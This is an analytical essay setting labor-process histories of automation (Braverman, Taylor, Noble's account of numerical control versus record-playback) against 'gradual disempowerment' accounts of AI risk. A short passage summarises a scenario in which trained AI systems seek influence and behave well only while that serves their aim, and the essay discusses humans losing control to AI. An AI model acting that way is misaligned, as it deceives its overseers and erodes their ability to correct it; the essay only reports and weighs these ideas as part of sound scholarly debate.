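# Labor-process histories of automation as a reply to accounts of AI drift

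## What does the labor-process reply say about AI drift?

Labor-process histories of automation are studies of how machines came into workplaces, who chose them, and what those people hoped to get. The labor process is the way managers and workers organize and control work once workers are hired. Much of this scholarship dates from the 1970s and 1980s, and its best-known case is numerical control (NC), which means running a machine tool from coded instructions that a programmer usually prepares away from the machine. Historians who went through the records described NC as the result of choices, rather than the inevitable next step in metalworking technology that it could easily seem. Managers, military buyers and engineers had several workable ways to automate, and they chose among them, often with the aim of gaining control over workers.

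Drift accounts of AI risk resemble the story those historians attacked. In these accounts, humans lose control of their society through many separate decisions, made under pressure from competition and incentives, without anyone intending it. The labor-process reply is that identifiable groups chose, in their own interest, the automation that others presented as inevitable, and that AI should be examined in the same way. The reply borrows from historians who wrote decades before anyone put the worry about AI in these terms, so their evidence may not support every part of it.

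### How control could drift away

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the drift account in full. It argues that governments, markets and cultures have served people tolerably well so far for two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems have also needed people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and that need has kept the systems roughly in line with human interests even when nobody was consciously steering. This need is easy to overlook because no one has ever seen a large society that could do without its population.

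AI could remove employers' need for workers. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of US GDP, and around 60% of GDP has gone to pay for labor for over a century, so the economy currently depends on people as both consumers and workers. If AI systems do the work, most households stop receiving wages and spend less, which gives firms less reason to make what those households want. Workers' deliberate means of pressure also weaken, since a strike has little force against an employer who can operate without the strikers.

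On this account, firms would hand decisions to AI mainly because their rivals will. A company that insists on close human oversight will decide more slowly than one that doesn't, and may eventually be unable to compete. A firm can also copy an AI system for the price of the computing, while a human expert takes years to train. Employing people brings minimum wages, safety rules and social security contributions, while using AI brings few equivalents. The expectation that AI will take over a skill adds to the pressure, because people stop investing in that skill, which leaves fewer capable humans and makes the AI more necessary.

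The argument about the state is similar. Governments that depend on their citizens' taxes have to support those citizens' productivity, and governments that rely on human police and soldiers have to worry that those people will refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that taxes AI profits to a "rentier state", which lives on oil revenue or similar income and has less need to listen to its population. In culture, harmful beliefs used to be limited because they tended to die out with the people they ruined. Beliefs that AI systems can create and pass on among themselves would no longer face that limit.

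People also cannot count on one of these systems to protect them from another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, it replaces lost wages but leaves people dependent on a state that no longer needs them. Meanwhile, companies can spend their growing profits on influencing policy and public opinion. In the milder outcome, people stay comfortable, perhaps richer than before, but have less and less say over what the economy produces. In the severe one, they cannot afford land, energy or food because AI-run activity drives up prices.

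Kulveit and colleagues conclude that all this could come from "the natural evolution of current trends and incentives". The labor-process reply disputes the word "natural". The paper claims less than that word suggests, since it calls the outcome a risk, lists ways to intervene, and says that intervention is still possible. It also includes interested parties, such as AI companies that oppose regulation for the sake of future profits, and states that may like AI administrators because software, if they can control it, does not build independent power bases as human officials do. A labor history might describe the states' motive in the same way. Both sides accept that some people gain from automation and push for it. They disagree about whether those people's choices explain the direction of events, or whether competition would have produced much the same direction whoever was choosing.

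It is also an argument based on mechanisms rather than measurements. The GDP shares describe an economy that still needs people, so they cannot show that AI will end that need.

### Where the idea came from

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) gave an earlier version, describing what happens if people fail to build AI systems that try to do what their users intend. It argues that machine learning is good at pursuing goals that can be measured over short periods, such as profit or the number of reported crimes, and much worse at pursuing what those numbers stand for. As society hands over more decisions, the numbers reflect the real goals less and less, and people gradually lose the ability to correct the course by reasoning. Christiano also describes a more abrupt failure, in which training produces systems that seek influence for its own sake and behave well only while that serves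 their aim.

He also concedes that, over the short term, the forces taking control away from humans would not look very different from corporate lobbying against the public interest. If so, finding lobbyists and self-interested executives behind today's AI deployments is not evidence for one account over the other, since both predict them.

Much of the vocabulary for harm without a culprit comes from Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. People usually sorted AI risks into misuse, where someone uses a system unethically, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added structural risk, which arises from the incentives and relations among actors. They distinguish it by asking what would happen if one agent behaved differently. Stopping a malicious user or making an engineer more careful would make misuse or an accident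 much less likely, but would leave a structural risk about the same. They compare structural risk to an avalanche, where asking why the slope got so steep may help more than asking what set the snow moving.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's best example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that it had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the collision. Engineers had switched the emergency brake off because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe take this as a lesson about career and market pressures. A labor historian could begin with the same facts by asking who wanted the brake off, who could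 have ordered it back on, and who was put in danger.

Both readings seem correct but incomplete, and the one-agent test gives no reason to prefer either. If managers across an industry want the same thing from a machine, replacing one of them changes very little, so the outcome counts as structural even though it follows from what managers want. The labor-process reply is usually about groups like this, so showing that no single executive made the difference is not enough to refute it.

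### What the reply is arguing against

The labor-process historians argued against technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt to it. Noble (1979), in *Social choice in machine design*, described the "hard" form of this view, in which technology has its own internal dynamic and a single path of development, and its social effects follow automatically. Winner (1977), in *Autonomous Technology*, thought "technological drift" might be a better label than determinism when many innovations interact in ways nobody foresaw and carry societies toward uncertain destinations.

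Winner's phrase is close to the present-day worry, and it shows why an argument against hard determinism may not answer that worry. Kulveit and colleagues attribute the pressure to other people and institutions, not to an inner logic of machines. They cite Dafoe's 2015 argument that economic and military competition constrains outcomes on a large scale even if everyone remains free, locally and for a while, to act uncompetitively. Proving that engineers knew how to build a different machine does not refute this argument. A historian would also have to show that a firm that bought the different machine could have stayed in business.

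Even so, determinist talk about AI is common. In *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (Technology and Society, 2026), the historian G. Pascal Zachary observes that scholars mostly think society shapes technology, while nearly every influential American who speaks about AI presents it as at some level out of control. His main example is a twelve-minute video from 2025 by Senator Bernie Sanders. Sanders also says in the video that AI should not just enrich "a small number of multi-billionaires", so a speaker can treat a technology's arrival as a given and still name who benefits from it.

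### The reply in five steps

Put as an argument, the reply runs like this:

1. People described one path of automation as technically or economically necessary. (Historical claim.)
2. The records show that workable alternatives existed. (Historical claim.)
3. Identifiable people rejected those alternatives, partly to gain control over workers. (Historical claim.)
4. AI deployment is similar in the relevant respects. (Analogy.)
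5. So what looks like drift is the exercise of power, and the remedy is to redistribute power. (Inference.)

Archival evidence can support or weaken the historical claims. Noble's later book on machine tools, *Forces of Production*, makes the strongest case for them. According to its publisher's summary, managers had equally promising methods available but rejected them because those methods left control of production with skilled workers. The book is mainly concerned with how numerical control beat record-playback, a method that copied a machinist's own motions. The evidence has to be good because it is hard to establish that a rejected method was workable. A method that loses an early contest gets no more money and never matures, so its later weakness is little evidence against it, but its early promise doesn't show that it would have worked.

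Motive is even harder to establish. *Labor, Capital, and Machine*, a 2026 paper that brings labor process theory to researchers on human-computer interaction, reports Thompson's observation that control is rarely the stated purpose of a new technology, although the desire to manage labor is often an unstated part of the case for investing in it. This is plausible but hard to test, because any memo that mentions only costs can be dismissed as hiding the real reason. Historians need firmer evidence, such as private correspondence or a purchase that made little financial sense unless the buyer also wanted control. The paper also notes that critics of Harry Braverman, whose theory of deskilling started much of this work, have denied any simple link between technology and loss of skill. A memorial from the Society for the History of Technology calls the reception of Noble's book distinctly polarized.

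A statement from the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023) comes close to making the labor-process reply about AI directly. Answering an open letter that spoke of society having to adapt to AI, it denied that the race toward larger systems was preordained and called it "a set of decisions driven by the profit motive". This usefully corrects talk of destiny, but it does not contradict the drift account, which also counts profit among the incentives firms follow. To do that, the reply needs a more specific finding about AI, like the one Noble claimed for machine tools, that decision-makers rejected an option because it left power with people they did not want to have it, even though it would have served the business about as well.

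The two cases would be similar enough if there were alternative ways of deploying AI that work, people with the authority to choose them, and competition weak enough for those people to survive the choice. A historian can look for these conditions after the event, but this is harder while the alternatives are still unproven. Zachary quotes a later essay in which Winner complained that the scholarly theories were good at reconstructing past choices but "distinctly impotent" when faced with present ones.

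More archival work also cannot show what happens when almost nobody's work is needed, which is the case at the center of the drift account. When NC took decisions away from machinists, their employers still needed workers, and governments still needed taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues point out that every past abuse of power took place in systems that relied on people, and that these systems tended to fail if they neglected basic human needs for too long. Labor historians can tell us a lot about how managers behave when a machine could give them control, but they have only been able to study automation with that limit in place.

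The closing inference contains two claims, and either could be true without the other. Even if managers choose AI systems partly for control within their own firms, it doesn't follow that any of them chose a society in which human labor no longer counts for anything. Thousands of deliberate attempts to gain local control could add up to a result that nobody wanted, which would be both an exercise of power and a case of drift. Writers on power concentration, who worry about a small number of people holding most of the power in a society, would want to know whether a few people end up with the gains or everybody loses them.

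Whether giving workers more power would help depends on why executives reject a workable system. Giving employees a say in the purchase may well change the outcome if executives object to leaving employees in charge. But if they reject the system because a cheaper rival would ruin them, a worker-owned cooperative would face the same rival.

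## Why would managers want machines that take skill away from workers?

A machine that needs less skill may let managers pay lower wages, and it may also leave fewer decisions to the workers who run it. The difference matters for the drift account because competition explains the desire for lower wages more easily than the desire for control. In *Labor and Monopoly Capital*, Braverman (1974) gave labor-process historians a theory linking the two. He argued that employers need control because they buy a worker's capacity to work rather than a fixed amount of work, and that breaking up skilled jobs gives them both control and cheaper labor.

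Braverman had been both a worker and a manager. He served an apprenticeship as a coppersmith, spent fourteen years in the metal trades, and later helped run two publishing houses, where he designed some of the office routines. He was also a Marxist and took the core of his theory from Marx.

### Employers buy time, not work

A firm that hires a worker for the day buys, in Braverman's words, "the power to labor over an agreed period of time". Unlike a firm buying steel, it can't know beforehand how much it will get, because the amount of work done depends on the worker's skill and mood, the tools, and how closely somebody is watching. The employer's profit depends on output, but the worker has little reason to care about it because it belongs to the employer. On this theory, management exists to deal with the gap between the labor time a firm buys and the work it gets.

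For a long time many employers tried to avoid the problem by paying for finished goods. Merchants handed out materials to households and paid by the piece, an arrangement historians call the putting-out system. In coal mines, contractors took on work at an agreed price and hired their own helpers, sometimes as many as 150 men. This gave the capitalist a predictable cost per unit, but he also faced late deliveries, uneven quality and a good deal of theft, and because he stayed out of the workplace he couldn't change how anyone did the work. Employers who brought workers under one roof could set their hours, watch them, and reorganize their work.

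Braverman thought this reorganization could go further with people than with any other creature, because people can separate conception (planning work) from execution (carrying it out). A person can plan a job for someone else, who need not understand the plan to do the work, whereas a spider can't plan a web for another spider to spin.

### The saving in wages

A tinsmith who needs a hundred funnels can save many hours by marking out all the pieces, then cutting them all, then rolling them all, instead of making one funnel at a time. Braverman used this example to show that dividing a job into steps is ordinary good sense among craftsmen, and that the tinsmith keeps his craft when he does it. An employer goes further and gives each step to a different person.

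Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who designed early calculating machines, explained in 1832 why dividing a job by skill saves employers money. If one person does the whole job, the employer has to hire someone skilled enough for the hardest part and pay them the same wage for the easy parts. In an invented example, a job takes ten hours, only one of which needs skill. A skilled worker at $30 an hour costs $300 for the whole job. If the skilled worker does only that one hour and someone who earns $12 an hour does the other nine, the job costs $30 plus $108, or $138.

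Nobody in this example works any faster. The $12 worker could even be much slower, taking up to twenty-two and a half hours on the easy part before the divided job cost as much as the undivided one. Babbage's real figures came from English pin-making, where the labor bill would have more than doubled if craftsmen had done every step at the same speed. Braverman added the American meatpacking line, where the men who took a carcass apart had more than thirty specialties, with nine positions for the hide alone, and twenty rates of pay, from 16 to 50 cents an hour.

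Low-paid work can still be skilled. Berg (1988), in *Will the Real Bosses Please Stand Up*, points out that employers in the early workshops valued the dexterity of women and children but did not pay for it. One overseer in nineteenth-century Birmingham complained that girls who started at nine were less nimble than girls who started at seven. Some of the $18 gap between the two invented workers might therefore reflect who they are rather than what they can do. An employer who divides the job between them saves the same money, but by underpaying for skill rather than removing it.

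An employer can make Babbage's saving without wanting control over workers, and can also gain from control without making that saving. Suppose the worker paid $30 an hour takes ten hours over a job that she could do in six. An employer who can set the pace saves $120 without replacing her or cutting her hourly wage. If skilled and unskilled workers earned the same, dividing the job would save nothing on Babbage's principle, but an employer might still divide it so that no single employee could hold up the work or hide how long it takes.

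Control over the pace of work makes money, because a firm that sets the pace can undercut one that doesn't. This is a problem for the labor-process reply, since evidence that managers wanted control does not show that they were free of competitive pressure.

### Taylor's answer

Frederick Winslow Taylor, the American engineer who founded "scientific management" at the end of the nineteenth century, had fought over the pace of work both as a worker and as a boss. As a machinist at the Midvale Steel Works, he joined the other men in holding output to about a third of what they could have produced. Then the company made him a gang boss, and he spent two or three years trying to force output up. He laid men off, but their replacements adopted the old pace. He taught laborers to run lathes in return for a promise to work faster, and when they adopted the old pace too, he cut their piece rate in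 half. Machinists broke parts of their machines to show that he was overdriving them. He fined them for every breakage until they gave in.

This is Taylor's own account, told to a congressional committee a quarter-century later, and it presents him rather favorably. But he conceded that the machinists had good reason to hold back. When workers produced more, employers cut the price per piece, so the men would have worked harder for about the same money. Taylor said he had told them he would hold back too in their place.

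Taylor concluded that orders and discipline would never be enough while the workers knew more about the job than their managers did. He put the machinists' combined knowledge and skill at ten times his own. Braverman found three principles in the system Taylor built on this experience. Managers first collect what the workers know and turn it into rules, so that the work no longer depends on anybody's craft. They then move the planning from the shop to an office. Finally, they use the knowledge they now hold to give each worker detailed instructions on what to do, how to do it and how long to take.

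Taylor certainly wanted cheaper labor. He wrote that employers would not see the "full possibilities" of his system until men "of smaller calibre and attainments" ran almost all the machines. Yet his best-known case, loading pig iron at the Bethlehem Steel Company, involved hardly any skill to remove. A gang was carrying ninety-two-pound bars up a plank onto railroad cars, at about 12½ tons per man per day, and Taylor decided that a first-class man should load 47. His gains there therefore came from dictating the pace and the method. How much he gained is uncertain, since Braverman himself regarded most of Taylor's "experiments" as exaggerated demonstrations.

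### From instructions to machines

Taylor changed how managers organized work more than he changed the tools. But once managers have reduced a job to simple motions, engineers can more easily build a machine to perform them, and managers can use the machine to hold workers to the plan. A foreman has to notice when somebody ignores an instruction card, but an assembly line brings the next car whether or not he is watching. In 1972, the line at the General Motors plant in Lordstown, Ohio, was designed to bring one every thirty-six seconds.

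Managers choosing between machines would therefore consider how far each one centralized control as well as how much it produced. Noble later used archives on machine tools to examine this idea. Braverman did not think machinery had to work this way, and he used pin-making as a counterexample. Adam Smith had described about eighteen separate operations in making a pin, many of them done by different people. By the 1970s a single machine turned coils of wire into packaged pins, and Braverman saw no reason why a group of workers could not share the work of running, repairing and improving such machines without any loss of output. This is plausible, but he was describing a possibility rather than an existing factory.

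He also saw more of this change as inevitable than his later reputation suggests. He called the move from traditional to science-based production inevitable, and he welcomed it. He even thought that the labor market eventually forced capitalists to follow Babbage's principle. Once enough employers have divided their jobs, fewer people learn a whole craft, and an employer who would prefer all-round workers has trouble finding any. The book that started the labor-process debate thus contains a small drift account, similar to the trap that Kulveit and colleagues describe for AI, in which people stop learning the skills that they expect machines to take over.

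### Did control come before efficiency?

The economist Stephen Marglin took the argument about control further in "What Do Bosses Do?" (1974), which claims that hierarchy at work served control before it served efficiency. As Berg sets it out, Marglin's argument concerns two historical steps. First, under the putting-out system, merchants gave workers narrow tasks, kept to themselves the knowledge of how to buy materials and sell the product, and used debt to bind workers to them. Later, capitalists gathered the workers into factories. Marglin argued that each step made it easier for the capitalist to capture the surplus, and denied that either was technically superior to the alternatives.

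His best evidence was that some early factories used the same spinning jennies and hand looms that people used in cottages. If the equipment was the same, the owner's advantage had to come from something else, such as closer supervision or less theft.

But if the boss contributed nothing, workers could have set up without him and kept his share. The economist Paul Samuelson had already made the general point that under perfect competition labor might as well hire capital. Berg gives part of an answer: merchants often controlled credit. A workshop without a boss may never open, even if it would be just as efficient as one with a boss, because nobody will lend its members the money.

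David Landes, an economic historian, replied to Marglin in "What Do Bosses Really Do?" (1986). He granted that employers wanted more control over the work but denied that this was enough to explain the rise of factories. Cottage production was so cheap, he argued, that factories could beat it only once they had powered machines. He also thought that specialization did cut costs, partly for Babbage's reason. If he was right, factories would have spread regardless of how employers felt about discipline.

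Berg finds both Landes's and Marglin's accounts too simple. Landes saw virtually no resistance to the early textile machines, even though rioters in 1779 attacked ten factories and effectively destroyed the largest, in which the inventor Richard Arkwright was a partner. According to a letter from the time, Arkwright's supporters collected 1,500 small arms and a battery of cannon at his mill in Cromford. Marglin concentrated on the factory and neglected the machine, which Marx had considered a far stronger means of control than any overseer.

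Arkwright's spinning machine, the water frame, fits neither account neatly. A hand-turned replica in London's Science Museum spins well, so families might have used small versions at home. Berg quotes the historian R. L. Hills, who suspected that Arkwright decided to license the machine only in units of a thousand spindles, which made economic sense only in a water-powered mill. Cottagers would have copied a small machine in private, making the patent worthless. Arkwright lost the patent in 1785, but by then nobody thought of the water frame as a small machine. If Hills was right, Arkwright did choose the factory for control, but over his invention rather than over workers, and the machine stayed in factories even after he lost the patent.

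Marglin's case seems stronger for the first factories than for the powered mills that followed. Some of those first factories had no better equipment than a cottage. Even a workable alternative may not last. The artisan clothiers of Yorkshire, some of whom ran mills cooperatively, did well until the last quarter of the nineteenth century. Berg attributes their decline to changing markets, competition, the centralization of finance, and the fading of community values that had kept families working hard for little return.

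### An early test: the self-acting mule

The spinning mule was a large machine that drew out and twisted many cotton threads at once. On early versions, a skilled spinner had to move the carriage and control the winding by hand. Employers needed this skill, and spinners used that leverage to strike for better pay. During a strike in the 1820s, employers asked the Manchester engineer Richard Roberts for a mule that did this work by itself. He patented one in 1825 and an improved version in 1830. Andrew Ure, an enthusiast for the factory system, wrote in 1835 of taking work away from the "cunning workman" and giving it to a mechanism that a child could watch over.

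The motive here was unusually plain, yet the spinners kept their place. William Lazonick, in a 1979 article on the self-acting mule, found that in Britain they remained the senior workers on the new machines. They recruited, supervised and paid the piecers, the assistants who joined broken threads, and employers found it convenient to leave this job to them. Unions later defended the arrangement, but their strength explains its early years less well, because Beatrice and Sidney Webb, the historians of trade unionism, thought that the spinners' organizations were impermanent and had limited influence until 1850.

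In *Production Relations, Labor Productivity, and Choice of Technique*, Lazonick (1981) later compared British and American cotton spinning in the second half of the century. He argued that relations between employers and workers affected wages, productivity and the choice of technique. The mule is therefore good evidence that employers sometimes buy machines to weaken skilled workers, though it provides little evidence that this works. Employers had bought a machine that could do without the spinner's skill, but they still needed somebody to manage the piecers.

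### Objections from other labor-process writers

In the few years after Braverman's death in 1976, several writers who shared his interest in control at work argued that he had portrayed managers as too uniform. Andrew Friedman, in *Industry and Labour* (1977), distinguished direct control, which resembles Taylor's system, from "responsible autonomy", in which managers give workers some freedom and status, hoping they will use their judgment for the firm. Managers have the most reason to do this with workers they cannot easily replace.

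The costs of close control support Friedman's case, and Braverman himself recorded some of them. At Ford's assembly plant in Wixom, Michigan, about 8% of the workers quit every month in 1969, and the company had to hire 4,800 people in a year to keep a workforce of 5,000. A manager facing that much turnover might well find it cheaper to trust workers than to control them closely.

Braverman had already given his answer when he wrote about the "job enrichment" schemes of the early 1970s. He compared them to cake mixes whose manufacturer had taken out the powdered egg so that housewives could add a fresh one and feel that they were baking. A bank in Richmond, Indiana, gave its tellers extra tasks to fill quiet periods, advertised the work as more interesting, and cut its staff from 123 to 104. This is a good answer to sham autonomy but a weak one where workers really do decide things that matter,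 and Friedman seems right that some do.

Richard Edwards, in *Contested Terrain* (1979), described three systems of control where Braverman had stressed one. In small firms, the boss gave orders and watched. Large factories built control into equipment such as the assembly line, but a few workers could then halt the whole plant by stopping one section. Big companies then relied more on written rules, job grades and promotion ladders, which reward employees for staying and behaving well. Managers who use a promotion ladder can control people without taking away their skill, and may even want them to acquire more.

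John Bellamy Foster, in his introduction to the 1998 edition of Braverman's book, answers that all such systems are modifications of the tendency Taylor expressed. Braverman had made a similar point about the psychologists and personnel departments of his own time, who he thought adjusted workers to jobs that engineers had already designed. Foster's answer is fair for the assembly line, where a promotion ladder doesn't change the job itself. But it is too broad as a general defense, because if every form of management is a modification of Taylor's, no discovery about management could count against the theory.

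Michael Burawoy worked for about ten months as a machine operator in a Chicago engine plant in the 1970s, and in *Manufacturing Consent* (1979) he asked why the workers put in as much effort as they did. They had turned the piece-rate quota into a game, which they called "making out". They became absorbed in beating the quota, and by playing they accepted the rules. Anderson, Ling and Brophy (2026), in *Introduction*, describe his argument as a critique of Braverman's focus on the objective qualities of the labor process, meaning how managers arrange work rather than how workers experience it.

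Braverman's defenders reply that he left workers' experience out on purpose. The economist Paul Sweezy said so in his foreword to the first edition, and called it a task for somebody else. But Burawoy's work also challenges Braverman's main argument, which was that because employers buy workers' time, they must take control of the work to get enough out of it. If workers willingly close part of the gap between the time bought and the work done, it no longer follows that employers must take control.

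These objections strengthen the labor-process reply in one respect. Friedman, Edwards and Burawoy all describe ways for managers to get work out of people without removing their skill, which makes it more reasonable to ask why a particular manager did not use them. If there were no such alternatives, a firm that bought skill-reducing machines would have had no choice.

### Did Braverman say that all work loses skill?

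Critics have often reduced Braverman's argument to the claim that work under capitalism steadily becomes simpler. Jacobin's *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman’s Labor and Monopoly Capital* argues that Braverman considered that claim an oversimplification. Foster notes that Braverman did not use the word "deskilling", which means reorganizing a job so that it needs less knowledge and judgment.

Braverman accepted that the average scientific and technical content of work had risen. He thought this was true almost by definition, since production had come to use more science. But he argued that the knowledge was collecting among engineers and managers rather than spreading among everyone who did the work. A rise in average skill therefore does not refute him, because a few people may have gained a great deal while most lost.

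The defense covers less than Braverman's admirers sometimes imply. He also wrote that the skill of the mass of workers falls absolutely, not only relative to that of engineers. Evidence that most workers in automated plants had gained skill would count against that claim. Foster restates the question as whether most workers end up in less skilled positions. One of the studies he cites, on the American class structure, found that jobs with little control over the work expanded during the 1960s while jobs with a lot of autonomy declined. A study of one decade in one country is weak support for a claim about capitalism as a whole. Foster also calls deskilling a general tendency that other forces may modify, but he doesn't say how much modification would show that the tendency doesn't exist.

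## Why did numerical control win over record-playback?

If managers choose machines partly for control, there should be cases where they could choose between two workable machines and took the one that left workers less to decide. Noble thought he had found such a case in the choice between numerical control and record-playback. Chapters 5 to 7 of *Forces of Production* (1984) follow the two technologies from their inventors in the 1940s until American industry had settled on numerical control.

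Factories already had automatic machines for long runs of identical parts, but retooling them cost too much for small batches. Most metal parts came in small batches, and machinists made those on general-purpose lathes and milling machines. Numerical control and record-playback were both meant to automate this work with a machine that could switch to a new job when somebody changed its tape, but they gave the task of making the tape to different people.

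### One part, two kinds of tape

Suppose a shop has to make forty steel plates, each with one curved edge. With an ordinary milling machine, a machinist works from a drawing and decides himself the order of the cuts, how fast the cutter turns and how fast the metal moves past it. He measures and adjusts as he goes. Machinists learned much of this on the job, and according to Science for the People's *Technology and Productivity*, it included knowing whom to ask for more information.

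With record-playback, the machinist makes the first plate in much the same way. For the curve, he may guide a stylus along a template of the right shape while the cutter copies its motion. A recorder stores all these movements on tape. To make the other thirty-nine plates, somebody clamps in fresh metal and plays the tape, and motors repeat what the machinist did without his ever having to explain it. Lawrence Peaslee, who helped build General Electric's version, noted that the tape even captured adjustments for wear that a machinist made without thinking.

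With NC, nobody has to make a first plate by hand. A programmer in an office works from the drawing to find the path of the cutter's center, which has to run one cutter radius outside the finished edge. He divides the curve into short straight lines, writes down how far each one goes and how long the cutter should take, and punches this into a tape as coded numbers. In the machine MIT built, a control unit turned the numbers into electrical pulses, and each pulse moved the work by 0.0005 inch. A line that runs one inch across and half an inch up, for example, would need 2,000 pulses to one motor and 1,000 to another in the same time. Sensors measured the actual position so the control unit could correct any error.

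The programmer has to put into numbers what the machinist did partly by sight, sound and feel. He also has to anticipate everything, because the machine cuts whatever is on the tape, including his mistakes. The knowledge needed for the first plate therefore moves to the office, along with the choice of speeds.

The two techniques are much more alike for the remaining plates. Designers of both expected an unskilled operator to load and unload the metal. Noble thinks nearly all of these designers were too optimistic, because someone has to notice when tools wear or the metal varies.

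East Tennessee State University's *Numerical Control Programming* calls the player piano an ancestor of numerical control (NC). Noble uses the same comparison on pages 147 to 150 but distinguishes two kinds of piano roll. Makers of early rolls marked out each note from the printed score, which resembles NC programming. Later makers recorded a pianist at the keyboard, which resembles record-playback.

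Harry Palmer, a manager on General Electric's record-playback project, called the technology a "multiplier for the few outstanding machinists", meaning that a company could employ fewer machinists. It was not designed to protect them. But each new part would need a new recording, so a shop would have to keep some skilled machinists, who would keep some say over how the work ran.

### Parsons and MIT

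NC began as a way to make better templates. John Parsons's company in Traverse City, Michigan, made helicopter rotor blades, and its workers checked each blade's shape against about twenty metal templates. To make a template, a layout man plotted seventeen points along a two-foot curve, joined them by eye with a drawing aid, and cut and filed the metal to the line. The template could be off by two hundredths of an inch. Parsons rented an IBM calculating machine, and his engineer Frank Stulen used it to work out two hundred points instead. A machinist read the positions from a list and drilled a hole at each one, and the layout man filed off the tiny ridges that remained. The tolerance fell from nine thousandths of an inch to one thousandth.

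The first "numerical control" was therefore a man reading numbers off a sheet of paper. The layout man, Jerry Wyatt, was delighted, because most of his tedious bench work had disappeared. Stulen recalled that the drilling now took little skill, so the company could hire cheaper labor, and he and Parsons later stressed this to the Air Force. Parsons then decided that the operator had become the main source of error and that punched cards might position the drill instead. Accuracy, lower wages, and less dependence on the worker all gave him reason to remove the machinist's judgment, and it is hard to say which mattered most to him.

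In 1948 Parsons saw drawings for new military aircraft whose wing sections combined the skin and its stiffening ribs in one piece of metal. He doubted that anyone could machine them by existing methods. In June 1949 the Air Force gave him $200,000 and twenty-one months to build a milling machine that could cut such shapes automatically. He hired MIT's Servomechanisms Laboratory to supply the control system. During the war the laboratory had built many servomechanisms, which are motor systems that measure and correct their own output, for aiming guns.

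The laboratory wanted a bigger project than Parsons's. His design made a series of straight cuts and left a worker to file the surface smooth. MIT's engineers wanted to steer the cutter continuously in three directions at once, so that it could carve any shape they could describe mathematically. This required far more computing, which suited them because MIT was building a general-purpose computer called Whirlwind. The Navy was losing patience with Whirlwind's cost, and Jay Forrester, who ran the project, needed to find uses for it. Gordon Brown, who directed the laboratory, had also been looking for an experimental system for testing a recent doctoral thesis. He told MIT's contracts director that the staff should work on "what Parsons thinks they now need" while developing a longer-term program of their own.

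Parsons complained that they had "gone and complicated the problem", but he lost one argument after another. He gave up his card reader, then his own milling machine, and finally his place in the project, when the Air Force contracted with MIT directly. By then his company was close to bankruptcy, so the Air Force had its own reason to drop him. In September 1952, MIT demonstrated the machine to representatives of 130 companies, and the feature articles did not mention Parsons.

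Managers' desire for control over workers played almost no part in this episode. NC became complicated because engineers wanted an interesting problem and a use for their computer. Some also had money at stake. Brown was a director of Ultrasonic, a company that went into machine-tool controls, and by 1953 three-quarters of its key staff had come from his laboratory. These were identifiable people pursuing their own interests, as the labor-process reply requires, but Braverman's theory would not have predicted those interests.

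Engineering histories tend to pass over the quarrel. SCM Group's *History of CNC Machining* (2013), which reprints part of a 1996 *American Machinist* article, goes from Parsons's idea to the MIT research in one sentence. Reintjes, who became director of the laboratory, wrote an insider's history, *Numerical Control* (1991), but he did not defend everything MIT did. Noble quotes him on page 133 as saying that the academics "should have been through" once the machine worked. Reintjes explained that the laboratory continued in order to make the idea practical. Noble adds that the project was by then paying for a significant part of the laboratory's operations.

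### Was numerical control cheaper?

In 1954 the laboratory asked two young MIT economists to compare the cost of parts made on its machine with estimates from ordinary machine shops in New England. The estimates varied widely, and the laboratory's costs were toward the high end, mainly because programming was expensive. George Newton, a senior member of the staff, wrote back that he was "somewhat puzzled" about how to word the report so that readers would not infer that NC was uneconomic for these jobs. The final version said that NC was not "an unqualified economic success" but was still competitive with conventional methods. Reintjes approved publication and asked for a plug for the laboratory.

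This correspondence, which Noble quotes on pages 136 and 137, is among his best evidence. It dates from the time and makes it very unlikely that NC won because firms could already see that it saved money. It doesn't show whether record-playback would have been cheaper, because the economists compared NC only with ordinary machining.

Programming stayed difficult. MIT later developed a programming language called APT, with Air Force money and help from nineteen aircraft companies, so that a computer could do most of the calculation. But early APT programmers were all professional mathematicians, and the system needed the largest computers available, so small shops had no use for it.

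How much the military spent on numerical control is less certain than people often suggest. Lecture notes on Noble's 1979 essay give $62 million "in development alone", in an entry covering 1949 to 1959. The book's chapters on Parsons and MIT do not contain that figure. According to them, the first MIT machine took nearly a third of a million dollars and twelve person-years of engineering to get ready for demonstration. If the $62 million is right, it must include a great deal beyond that machine, perhaps the later contracts that brought NC into aircraft factories. Without a breakdown, we cannot tell from it how much the Air Force paid for one design rather than another.

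### General Electric's recorder

General Electric (GE) developed record-playback in Schenectady, New York, soon after a major strike. In January 1946, members of the United Electrical, Radio and Machine Workers walked out at GE plants there and elsewhere to demand a raise of $2 a day. GE settled in March for 18½ cents an hour, or $1.48 for an eight-hour day. Machinists and toolmakers had organized the union and still led it. Lemuel Boulware, the vice president who then took over labor relations, reportedly told managers that workers had got the idea they were "in the driver's seat" and that this had to be reversed.

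Later that year, two young engineers, Peaslee and Lowell Holmes, were looking for new uses for wartime electronics. Holmes had read a *Fortune* article called "Machines Without Men", and his superiors let him set up a project. Noble argues that the strike helps explain why management welcomed it. This is reasonable, but the evidence is mostly timing, and it doesn't explain a preference for NC in particular. After the strike, GE supported record-playback, which managers could also have seen as a way to need fewer machinists.

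By 1947 the engineers had a working system. It recorded each movement on magnetic tape as a phase shift between an electrical signal and a steady reference signal, so the result was still right if the tape stretched or shrank. It could reproduce the movements of a lathe or a stylus to within a thousandth of an inch, about as accurately as any template-copying machine on the market. The engineers did not tell the union about the project. They did all the machining for the recordings themselves, although the company employed some of the most skilled machinists in the world, so the demonstrations never showed what a first-rate machinist could do with the recorder.

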